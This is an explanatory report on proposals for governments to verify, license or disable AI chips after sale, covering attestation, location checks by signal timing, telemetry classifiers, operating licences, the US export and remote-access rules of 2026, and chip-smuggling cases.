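# Government Access Built into AI Chips: Why Rival Powers Answer in Kind, and Whether AI Hardware Splits into Separate Spheres

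## AI chips, who makes them, and what government access means

AI chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processors and Huawei's Ascend series, are processors used to train and run artificial-intelligence models. Government access to AI chips means any way for a state to learn about, permit or stop the use of a chip after its sale. Some forms are built into the chip itself, and others rely on laws that bind the chip's maker or owner. The United States, home to most of the firms that design advanced chips, has long relied on export licences, which determine who may buy them. It is now moving towards checks after the sale on where chips are and who uses them. If rival powers do the same, countries could split into separate camps that trust only their own AI hardware.

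### What the chips do and who makes them

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers using huge quantities of data, and running the model uses them to produce an answer. Both consist mostly of simple arithmetic that can be done in parallel, which suits graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first built for video games. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are more specialized chips designed for the same arithmetic. The largest models need many chips working together. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) write in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that large-scale AI work often takes thousands of chips in one power-hungry cluster.

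Chips vary so much in computing power that a simple count is misleading. The research group Epoch AI converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, by comparing peak operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs as 2.3 million H100s. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* gives the group's estimates of each major chipmaker's share of the computing power shipped between April and June 2026: Nvidia 62.5%, Google 25.4%, Amazon 4.6%, AMD 4.1% and Huawei 3.2%. The four American firms' true combined share is probably a little lower than the nearly 97% these figures add up to, since Epoch AI tracks only the largest designers and leaves out several smaller Chinese ones.

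Designing a chip and making it are separate businesses. An advanced AI chip needs a logic die (the silicon that does the calculating), stacks of high-bandwidth memory to feed it data, and advanced packaging to join the two. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 90% of leading-edge chips, and Samsung and Intel are the only other companies working at that level, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*. TSMC does all its advanced packaging in Asia, so dies from its Arizona factories go to Taiwan for packaging. Counterpoint Research (2026) puts the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung at 50% and 33% of the high-bandwidth memory market in the second quarter of 2026, and the American firm Micron at 18%.

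A newcomer would struggle at each of these steps, and making the logic die may not be the hardest. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Further upstream, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, recently showed a prototype of the light source for such a machine and promised a commercial version in three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) cites experts who doubt that China can build a viable machine within a decade.

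The AI chip supply chain gives a few governments unusual leverage, because a state with legal authority over even one indispensable supplier can set terms for buyers abroad. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold. Sastry and colleagues add that large clusters are hard to hide and computing power is easy to measure.

US authority over AI chips comes from American designs, tools and software rather than American factories. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in Mint, said that under 2% of the cutting-edge chips used in the United States were made there before the current building programme. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that US licensing covers AI chips above certain performance levels if they contain American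 components or were made with American tools or software. These rules apply to most of the AI chips TSMC makes, whoever the customer is.

China is the large exception to American dominance. Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28%, according to figures from the market researcher IDC reported in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*.

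### Four powers under one name

An export licence is hard to enforce once the chip has left the seller. According to CNAS, in 2024 neither exporters nor American officials could reliably tell who held a chip after export. In one case it describes, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

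Government access would close that gap, but the phrase covers four powers, and a state needs different things in place to use each one. Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated the readiness of 20 such mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Those ratings are the best guide to which mechanisms are possible now and which are still only proposals.

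**Location verification** means checking roughly where a chip is, usually by timing how long it takes to reply to a signal from a server at a known place. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. The method can show that a chip is outside China without revealing its exact location. The basic version needs only software on existing hardware. Ansari rates it as achievable in the near term and cites an estimate of under $1 million to set it up and maintain it over several years. A version that resists tampering by the chip's owner would need new hardware. A state can also require owners to register their chips and report when they move, though the Malaysian smuggler would presumably have filed false reports.

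To learn what a chip in a cloud company's data centre is used for, a government only needs to put a legal duty on the company. Cloud providers already record chip-hours, chip types, power draw and network traffic for billing. Such a duty would reach far, because five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the AI computing power that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025. The records also help show what the chips are doing. Ansari cites classifiers that distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, although nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their activity.

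A chip in its owner's building is harder to monitor. Software on today's machines can send telemetry, which is data that a chip or server regularly reports about its condition, location or use, but an owner who controls the machine may be able to block or falsify it. Attestation is a stronger method, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity and software that someone elsewhere can check. Current chips can produce simple attestations. According to Ansari, proving what a chip has computed well enough to convince a suspicious government still requires research and new hardware.

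A government can control who uses rented chips by legally requiring cloud companies to identify their customers and turn some away, though a customer can get around this by spreading its work over several providers or using one in another country. For chips that a buyer owns, the control is an operating licence, a renewable digital permission without which the chip will not run. This differs from an export licence, which permits a sale. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) suggests that makers could deliver an early version of the operating licence to exported chips through an update to their firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a device. A version that could withstand tampering by a determined owner would need a dedicated security module on the chip.

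**Switching a chip off.** A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely. Cloud companies can already do something similar by suspending an account. Disabling a chip in a foreign buyer's own rack would require new hardware if the buyer is determined to defeat the switch. Ansari judges the political obstacle to be larger, because many states would find it unacceptable for one party to control the switch.

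The last two powers overlap in practice. A kill switch stops a chip when someone uses it, while an operating licence stops the chip unless someone renews it. Whoever can refuse a renewal can therefore also stop the chip, though more slowly. One design that Ansari describes would cut a chip to 1% of its performance when its licence expired. So when a government says it wants licensing but no kill switch, the difference is smaller than it may seem.

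In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the new hardware, and Ansari allows another four years for the resulting chips to spread widely enough to matter.

### Access through the maker

A chip's maker can control it before any government can. Each later security check on a chip depends on its root of trust, the secret key and first-running code inside it. Nvidia fuses such keys into the H100 during manufacture, and the chip's start-up code accepts only firmware with a valid signature. This is ordinary good practice. Google uses similar mechanisms to check that the chips in its data centres haven't been compromised, and Apple uses them to keep unauthorised applications off iPhones. As a side effect, whoever holds the signing keys can change what the chip does long after it is sold.

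A state can also have its own access to chips. The notorious American case is the National Security Agency's Clipper chip, sold as a security product, which had a built-in way for officials to reach private data. CNAS calls this a backdoor, a word that usually means a hidden way into a device that bypasses its normal security. CNAS argues in both of its papers that location checks and operating licences do not need a backdoor. Yet in its description of an operating licence, the chip depends on a key renewed by "the manufacturer (or a regulator)". The same module would work with either, so whether a company or a government holds the access depends on who issues the key.

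Even where only the company holds keys, the law gives a state several ways to reach them:

- It can bargain. A firm that wants to sell abroad needs export permission, and CNAS proposed that the US Commerce Department promise better access to foreign markets to firms that build in a specified set of security features.
- It can order the work. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that the US government could use the Defense Production Act to make Nvidia give priority to a defence contract for designing these mechanisms.
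- It can regulate production. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) envisages an agreement among the states where the latest chips are produced, which could then require security features in every one of them. This lever belongs to Taiwan as well as to Washington.
- It can demand what the maker already has. If a company keeps records of where its chips are, a court order or a statute can reach those records with no change to the chip at all.

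A maker's assurance that it alone controls a chip is weaker than it appears, because the laws governing the maker can change after the sale even if the chip does not. CNAS recommends on-chip mechanisms partly because a government could have them installed first and decide later when to use them. That option might well deter foreign buyers.

### The claim in three links

The claim that government access will split the world's AI hardware combines three claims. The first is that one power, in practice the United States, makes government access after the sale a normal condition of owning an advanced chip. The second is that others respond in kind by refusing foreign chips, building their own, or mirroring, which means adopting a control because a rival has, or in the rival's form. The third is that the hardware then divides into attested spheres, groups of countries whose AI chips are vouched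 for by the same authority but not accepted or not trusted by outsiders. A full division would split the whole AI stack, including chip factories, chips, firmware, programming software, data centres and models.

Each link can fail independently of the others. The United States might settle for location checks and never require licences or kill switches, or it might drop the effort. Ansari raises the possibility that chip manufacturing will spread to more countries before the stronger mechanisms are ready, which would leave Washington with less bargaining power.

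Even if the first link holds, a rival could accept the checks because it needs the chips, or negotiate checks that both sides can use. If China does fully mirror American controls, it would still need enough chips to sustain its own sphere, and Huawei's 3.2% of shipped computing power is a small base. Much would also depend on third countries, which buy AI technology from the United States, China or both and may decline to choose between them.

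The claim needs all three links, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each link were 70% likely given the ones before it, the claim would have about a one-in-three chance of being true. The hardware could also divide without the first two links. Nvidia lost much of its share in China while Washington restricted what it could sell there and Beijing required companies to seek approval for the chips that remained legal. Neither policy involves access to a chip after its sale, so a divided market would not by itself show that government access had divided it.

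## How a chip can report its identity, location and use

Whether the United States can make access after the sale a normal condition of owning an advanced chip depends partly on how reliably the chip can report its identity, location and use. Labels and paperwork are weak evidence. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) summarises the indictment, which alleges that the men staged an inspection using dummy servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers after the real machines had left for China. If the maker has stored a secret in a chip, the working chip can use it to respond to a cryptographic challenge, which a dummy cannot do.

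### Attestation, step by step

A chip can prove its identity with a pair of matched numbers called keys. Whoever holds the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature without seeing the private key. If the private key exists only inside one chip, a valid signature shows that the message came from that chip.

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have had this ability since the H100 generation. It belongs to a security mode called confidential computing, which lets cloud customers run work on a machine without the cloud company reading their data. Nvidia has published only outlines of how the mode works, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced it together by intercepting the traffic between an H100 and its driver software. In outline, it goes like this:

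1. The process starts from the secret device key that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture. Every chip has a different one, and only a security processor inside the chip can read it. Nvidia also issues a certificate, which is a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.
2. When the chip starts, it checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware and computes a hash of each component, a short string that changes if anything in the component changes. Engineers call this measuring the firmware.
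3. The chip mixes its secret with these measurements to make a working key for signing reports, and uses the device key to certify the working key. Altered firmware would therefore yield a different working key.
4. Someone who wants to check the chip, the verifier, sends it a random number that nobody has used before. The chip returns a signed report containing its measurements and that number, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes. Because the number is fresh, an old report that somebody recorded earlier will not pass.
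5. The verifier checks the signature and follows the chain of certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate, of which it keeps its own copy. It asks an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate in the chain, and fetches from another the measurements that approved firmware ought to give. A single mismatch means the chip fails.

A chip that passes is a genuine Nvidia GPU running firmware that Nvidia has approved. The report doesn't include the chip's location, which *5G CATS* (2026) proposes to check over 5G. It also reveals little about a large training run. According to Ansari's taxonomy of April 2026, the main limitation was that confidential computing worked on only one GPU at a time, while frontier training uses hundreds or thousands. The protection has since expanded to systems with several GPUs on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, including encrypted links between the chips,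 according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). That paper covers only systems much smaller than a cluster of thousands.

Everything above depends on the device key staying secret. If someone extracted it, a different machine in another country could impersonate the chip. The key is stored on the chip and is very hard to extract, but *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that Nvidia did not design confidential computing to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the hardware. Nvidia designed it to protect a cloud customer's data from the cloud provider. In export control, the suspected attacker is the chip's owner, who has physical access and plenty of time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore treats protecting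 this key as the main security problem for any remote location check.

Tee and Happel suggest identifying chips without the key. No two chips come out of manufacturing identical, so a small program that makes parts of a GPU race one another gives slightly different results on each one. They ran such a program on 24 rented H200s and matched a new result to the right chip 98.8% of the time, or every time when they took the better of two runs. Twenty-four chips is a very small sample for a method that would have to tell millions apart, and they do not yet know whether a chip's results stay recognisable after shipping, ageing or a change of temperature.

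### Timing the answer

Satellite positioning would seem the obvious way to find a chip, but GPS signals are easy to fake and do not reliably get through the walls of a data centre. The alternative is to time the chip's signed answer to a server at a known place, which engineers call a landmark. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, worked through the idea in 2024. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* takes light in glass fibre to cover about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of round trip allows at most 100 km of distance:

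maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A reply after 10 ms therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark.

Suppose an American firm has permission to sell chips to a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, and a landmark in Singapore times a chip's reply. A chip 50 km away could in principle reply in half a millisecond, but cables take detours and the chip needs a moment to sign, so say the reply takes 4 ms. The chip must then be within 400 km of Singapore. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because light in a cable would need at least 26 ms for the round trip. It could still be in Kuala Lumpur rather than Johor, since Kuala Lumpur is only about 300 km from Singapore.

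If the chip is in Shenzhen, its reply takes at least 26 ms, and perhaps 40 ms on an ordinary connection. A 40 ms reply shows only that the chip is within 4,000 km of Singapore, an area that includes Shenzhen, Johor and most of South-East Asia. A chip in Johor on a badly congested line could take just as long to reply. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence", because a signal can be delayed but can't travel faster than light. Since a slow reply proves almost nothing about where the chip is, IAPS proposes that if a reply takes longer than a set time, the regulator should assume that the chip could be somewhere forbidden. In this example the limit would have to be 20 ms or less, because Hainan, China's southern island province, is only about 2,000 km from Singapore, closer than Shenzhen.

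The 200 km per millisecond figure is the speed of light in ordinary glass, but signals travel about 50% faster through the air, so a chip could be farther away than the test assumes. A cautious regulator could assume 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. With a 10 ms reply, the chip could then be up to 1,500 km away, and the shortest possible reply time from Shenzhen would fall to about 17 ms. The Johor chip would still pass comfortably. Elsewhere, many honest owners would fail the stricter test. IAPS applied it to real network timings and estimated that more than half of the chips that were near enough might be unable to prove it.

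How well this method works depends more on geography than on physics, because internet traffic does not take the shortest route. IAPS gives average round trips from Seoul of about 356 ms to Shanghai and 349 ms to Bratislava, although Bratislava is some nine times as far away. By the formula, 356 ms allows a distance of 35,600 km, but no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a landmark with that connection cannot rule out any location. The margin is also thin close to a forbidden country. Qingdao, on the Chinese coast, is about 600 km from Seoul, so a South Korean chip would have to answer a landmark in Seoul in under 6 ms to rule out Qingdao.

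Using more landmarks locates a chip much more precisely. Alpay and Alpay tested this on rented GPUs with a crude outside measurement that needs no help from Nvidia. For a machine that its provider said was in Sofia, they timed the connection to 30 reference points around the world. The tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, which ruled out New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik. For a Blackwell B200, 169 probes in a public measurement network timed their connections to the machine. The nearest took 0.79 ms, which put the GPU within 79 km of that probe, and the measurements together placed it within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named. Alpay and Alpay discarded a physically impossible time from one probe, which its owner had most likely registered in the wrong place. A landmark is only useful if the checker knows where it is and trusts whoever runs it. The tests also did not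 involve any attempt at deception.

Timing could be combined with Tee and Happel's fingerprints to remove the stolen-key problem, but their program would have to take almost exactly the same time on every run. It takes about 2.9 seconds, and the 26 ms that separates Singapore from Shenzhen is less than 1% of that, so even a 1% variation in running time would hide the difference between the two cities.

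A chip that does not respond is the hardest case. Location checks start only when someone installs the chip and connects it to a network, as Avellar and Grunewald note, so they don't cover the journey from factory to data centre. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that smuggled chips are typically diverted during that journey. Silence could still be a useful clue if a regulator kept a register of chips and knew that a particular one should be responding from Johor. But some data centres keep their machines offline for security, and chips also sit in warehouses or break, so a regulator that treated every silent chip as smuggled would accuse many innocent owners.

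Mulligan (2025), in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, argues that delaying a chip's replies would make the range of its possible locations so broad, perhaps the entire globe, that the range itself would look suspicious. That seems right for a chip whose neighbours all answer promptly, but much less so for one in a country with poor connections.

### Telemetry and what the chip is doing

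A chip's location in Johor does not show whether a customer is using it to train a military model. To find out, a government would want telemetry, such as the readings of power draw, temperature and memory use that Nvidia's GPUs constantly take. Software can collect these every second without slowing the work down. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine of these readings over 1,404 runs on nine GPU models and trained a classifier to distinguish AI training from other workloads. It was right 98.2% of the time. The readings contain none of the customer's code, data or model, so cloud customers should accept this method more readily than an inspection.

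The classifiers that Ansari cited had been tested only on customers who weren't hiding their work. Rahman and Tajdari also disguised training jobs as other kinds of work, and on the hardest cases accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. The classifier is therefore good for flagging jobs to investigate, but too unreliable to settle whether a job is training.

These results also assume that nobody has switched off or altered the readings. A cloud company can more or less guarantee that on the machines it rents out. On a machine the buyer owns, the chip could sign its readings, as it signs an attestation report. But Ansari warns that the counters on current chips are for debugging and that firmware can access them. Reusing these counters is the cheapest of the designs Ansari compares for metering a chip's work, and the weakest against an owner who means to cheat.

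A chip's power draw can be measured from outside, without relying on the owner's software. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes an experiment in which a probe recorded the power draw of a single H200 in five-second samples. A classifier distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, on models it had not been trained on. However, someone has to install the probe in person, and remote checks were supposed to make on-site inspectors unnecessary.

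Telemetry also does nothing by itself. Nvidia's opt-in fleet software, for instance, only reports, and leaves any action to the exporter or the regulator.

### Operating licences

A chip monitored through location checks and telemetry can stop reporting and keep working until somebody notices. A chip that needed an operating licence would stop working when the licence ran out, so its owner could not keep it running by disconnecting it from the internet.

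*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the scheme into a licence, a meter and a throttle. The licence is a small file, signed with the issuer's private key, that allows a named chip to do a set amount of work. The chip keeps the issuer's public key in memory that nobody can rewrite, so it can check the signature without contacting anyone, which is why researchers call the idea offline licensing. The meter counts the work, for example in clock cycles or energy. When the allowance runs out, the throttle cuts the chip's performance until a new licence arrives. Each licence has a number, and the chip rejects old numbers so that the owner cannot use the same licence twice.

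*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) gives a sample licence for 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A B200 runs at nearly 2 billion cycles a second, so the licence would last just under six days. The owner of 100,000 such chips would need some 17,000 new licences every day. Computers could easily issue these. The bigger risk is that a hack, bankruptcy or diplomatic quarrel could stop the issuer, which would halt the data centre within a week. Longer licences would reduce this risk but give a smuggler more time to use a stolen chip.

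The idea has a commercial precedent. Intel already sells licences that unlock functions on processors its customers have installed. Those customers have little reason to attack the mechanism, but the owner of a smuggled AI chip would have a strong one, because tampering with the meter or the throttle would let the chip run on an expired licence. Ansari describes one possible defence, which spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each able to halt some piece of essential logic. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Nobody has built a working version. The issuer's key is another weak point, since a thief who steals it can write licences for every chip that accepts it, while a key extracted from one chip only lets the thief impersonate that chip.

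### How ready the methods are

Ansari's taxonomy rates mechanisms on a four-step scale. A "currently deployable" mechanism already exists in production or as a working prototype. A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering but no basic research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no prototype, and a "speculative" one is a concept with no clear way to build it. Most of the ratings depend on whether the owner cooperates.

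| Method | Owner cooperates | Owner tries to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying work from cloud records and telemetry | Currently deployable | Near-term |
| Timing-based location check | Near-term | Requires R&D |
| Operating licence | Near-term, using today's security hardware | Requires R&D |
| Attesting what a chip has computed | No separate rating | Requires R&D |

The rating for location checks is, if anything, cautious. Engineers have already demonstrated a rudimentary version on H100s, using rented Google cloud servers as landmarks, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald describe the method as new but highly effective, and say the United States could put it in place in about a year. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months.

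The published cost estimates differ because they assume different numbers of landmark servers. IAPS's figure of under $1 million for several years assumed a few dozen. Later estimates call for 100 to 500, at about $25,000 a year each, which gives the $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year that Avellar and Grunewald quote, plus up to $1 million for the firmware. Nvidia could easily afford either amount.

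Estimates for operating licences have held up less well. In 2024, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* estimated that a firmware version could be ready within 12 months in the best case, and a sturdier hardware version in two to four years. Two years later, Ansari thought that a licence strong enough to resist a determined government still needed research. In the taxonomy, the mechanisms that a treaty between rivals would need most are generally also the least mature.

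### Who signs

Better engineering could fix many of these failures, but it would leave Nvidia in charge, which may be the larger worry for a foreign buyer. Attestation works because the verifier trusts Nvidia. Gu and colleagues show that Nvidia issues the root certificate, signs the firmware, runs the service that lists revoked certificates, and publishes the measurements that count as correct.

Nvidia could make a genuine chip look counterfeit to every verifier that follows the normal procedure by revoking its certificate, without touching the chip. It could also push owners into an update they did not want by dropping an old firmware version from its list. Its power to sign new firmware extends to the reports, because the firmware takes the measurements and writes them up.

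Attestation gives no protection against firmware changes made by Nvidia itself, because the verifier compares a chip's firmware with Nvidia's own list. If Nvidia added an unwelcome function, perhaps under a secret government order, and listed the new version as approved, the chip would pass every check. Outsiders would struggle to spot the change, because most of the relevant code is closed. Gu and colleagues found that with the H100's security mode switched on, 1,042 of its control-register fields still returned readable values to the host computer. They could not determine what every field did and called on Nvidia to explain them.

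Location checks would give the chipmaker more power. In Avellar and Grunewald's plan, chipmakers write the firmware update and set up the landmark network, so they would also own the clocks used to check location. Fingerprints reduce dependence on Nvidia's keys, but someone has to record each chip's fingerprint before sale, and whoever keeps that register decides which chips are genuine. Alpay and Alpay's outside measurement depends least on the maker, since a renter can record a GPU's fingerprint and check it again later without a key from the maker. They concede that it is weaker than attestation, and it cannot show what firmware the chip is running.

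A government that distrusts the American signature can run its own verifier, keep its own list of acceptable firmware versions and refuse updates it has not examined. It can also buy or build chips that use its own root certificate and, in China's case, its own cryptographic standards. But it cannot make an Nvidia chip accept firmware signed by anyone other than Nvidia.

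## What the United States now requires of chips abroad

As of early December 2026, US law requires companies to find out who uses AI chips abroad and, for some users, to ask Washington for permission first. No US rule yet requires a chip to report its location or stop working unless authorized, or obliges Nvidia to use its control over chips that foreign buyers own. Nvidia has voluntarily gone further and now requires some foreign customers to use tracking software. Congress is close to passing a bill that would require some form of location check.

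### Chips sold to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, rates chips by total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the largest number of operations it can do in a second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is handling. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), a TPP of 4,800 is enough by itself to bring a chip under control, and the rules also cover some chips with a TPP as low as 1,600.

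In January 2026 the Bureau relaxed its policy on sales to China. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse any application to export advanced AI chips there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with a case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, which lets in the H200. To get the review, the seller has to supply:

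- the buyer's procedures for checking its own customers, and the physical security of its site;
- a list of cloud customers who will use the chips remotely and who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent company is based there;
- if the buyer rents the chips out, confirmation that nobody will pass a model trained on them to a user the application does not name, unless the Bureau agrees;
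- evidence that sales of the chip to China will come to no more than half of its sales in the United States;
- a certificate from an independent American laboratory that has tested a sample of the shipment.

The laboratory checks only that the chips perform as the seller declared, to prevent anyone from shipping a faster chip as an H200. The condition on trained models is the broadest, because it covers what the buyer makes with the chip as well as the chip itself. The Bureau relies mostly on the buyer's own statements about compliance, which the seller passes on, but it reserves the right to check by "any methods it deems appropriate".

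The relaxation applied only to chips going to China itself. A Chinese company that wanted H200s for a data centre in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial, so it had a better chance of getting them for a data centre in China.

These conditions currently apply to little trade. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 to China under licence, although it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in the three months to October.

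### Computing rented to Chinese companies

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip can rent time on one in another country. As US controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, bringing in far more than the size of their economies would suggest. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this to data centres built to serve Chinese customers, and probably to smuggling. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that export controls did not cover selling computing power as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

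The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reversed that position on 19 November 2026. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The same rule applies to companies from Macau and from some 20 other countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran.

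In H200s, the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a rounder figure of 750, credited to TechCrunch. Since large-scale AI work often takes thousands of chips, the rule covers customers far smaller than a company training a frontier model. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the threshold as notably low. The new rule repeals the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan that was never enforced and would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

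Suppose a Malaysian company runs 2,000 H200s in Johor and rents 500 of them to a Chinese retailer for a chatbot. Those 500 chips total 7.9 million TPP, so the company does not need a licence for the customer. If the retailer asks for another 300, the total rises to 12.6 million and the company must apply to Washington for one, although no chip has moved. This applies even if the company bought the machines second-hand and has never dealt with an American exporter. If the retailer used the chips only to recommend products to shoppers, the company would be exempt, provided somebody reported the arrangement to the Bureau.

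The Bureau applies the rule to the Malaysian company by treating its change of customer as a "transfer (in-country)", which export law already covered. Splitting the work between two sites would not exempt the company if the sites operate as a single pool. Renting to a middleman would not exempt it either, because the rule also covers a non-Chinese customer who trains models for a Chinese company, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. After that they "face future export restrictions".

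Exporters must do much of the checking. They must obtain the data centre's records of its customer checks, including whether any customer has a Chinese owner. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the Bureau presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use. So a foreign data centre that wants more American chips has to show its customer records to its supplier, even if it has no Chinese customers.

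The rule also requires a licence for any advanced AI chip going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whatever its use, because the Bureau thinks smugglers are more likely to divert chips from there. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt, but their suppliers must send the Bureau monthly reports. According to the National Law Review (2026), the reports list the parties and their parent companies, the final destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The Commerce Department will also consider import restrictions and tougher licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

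The rule is broad, but its legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale doubts that existing law lets the Bureau regulate a service that one foreign company provides to another. The Bureau itself had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which passed the House but has not become law. Nvidia has also urged Congress to write the new rules into statute.

The Bureau also maintains that a 2023 ban already covered part of what it now forbids. In its reading, the ban on exporting chips "for an entity" based in China always applied to a data centre abroad if a Chinese company used more than half of its computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes such claims as contestable. The Bureau wants companies that broke the 2023 ban to report themselves, so some operators must decide whether to report conduct that may have been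 legal. The new rule is interim, and the Bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

### Chips that go missing

Customer records do not help once a chip has left the building. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He blamed a supply chain in which the chips pass through several companies after Nvidia sells them.

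The scale of chip smuggling into China is disputed. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group, cites an estimate that 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, were smuggled into the country in 2024. In October 2026 Nvidia told MIT Technology Review that the authorities and the press had found only insignificant diversion, according to the news site Infobae. Both could be true, because the estimate is meant to include undetected smuggling.

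In the best-known case, which is still unproven, US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in South-East Asia. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. American agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed's sites, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal inquiry. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports Huang's testimony that Nvidia was obstructed when it tried to inspect some shipments, but has found no proof of smuggling. Megaspeed maintains that it complies with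 export law.

The November rule now covers the rentals. The alleged smuggling was already illegal, and more than two years after the investigation began, it is still not publicly known whether the chips are where they should be. Regular location checks could have helped settle this, at least for chips that had been installed and connected before they were moved.

### Nvidia's own tracking

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a free tool for customers with GPUs in many places. Customers install it on their own servers, where it maps their GPUs, monitors the machines' health and cryptographically checks the chips' integrity. The code is open source, so customers can examine it. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it would help against smuggling.

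On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, fewer than were supposedly smuggled in 2024 alone. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, its new purpose is to verify which chips these companies have, and where, for Commerce Department audits.

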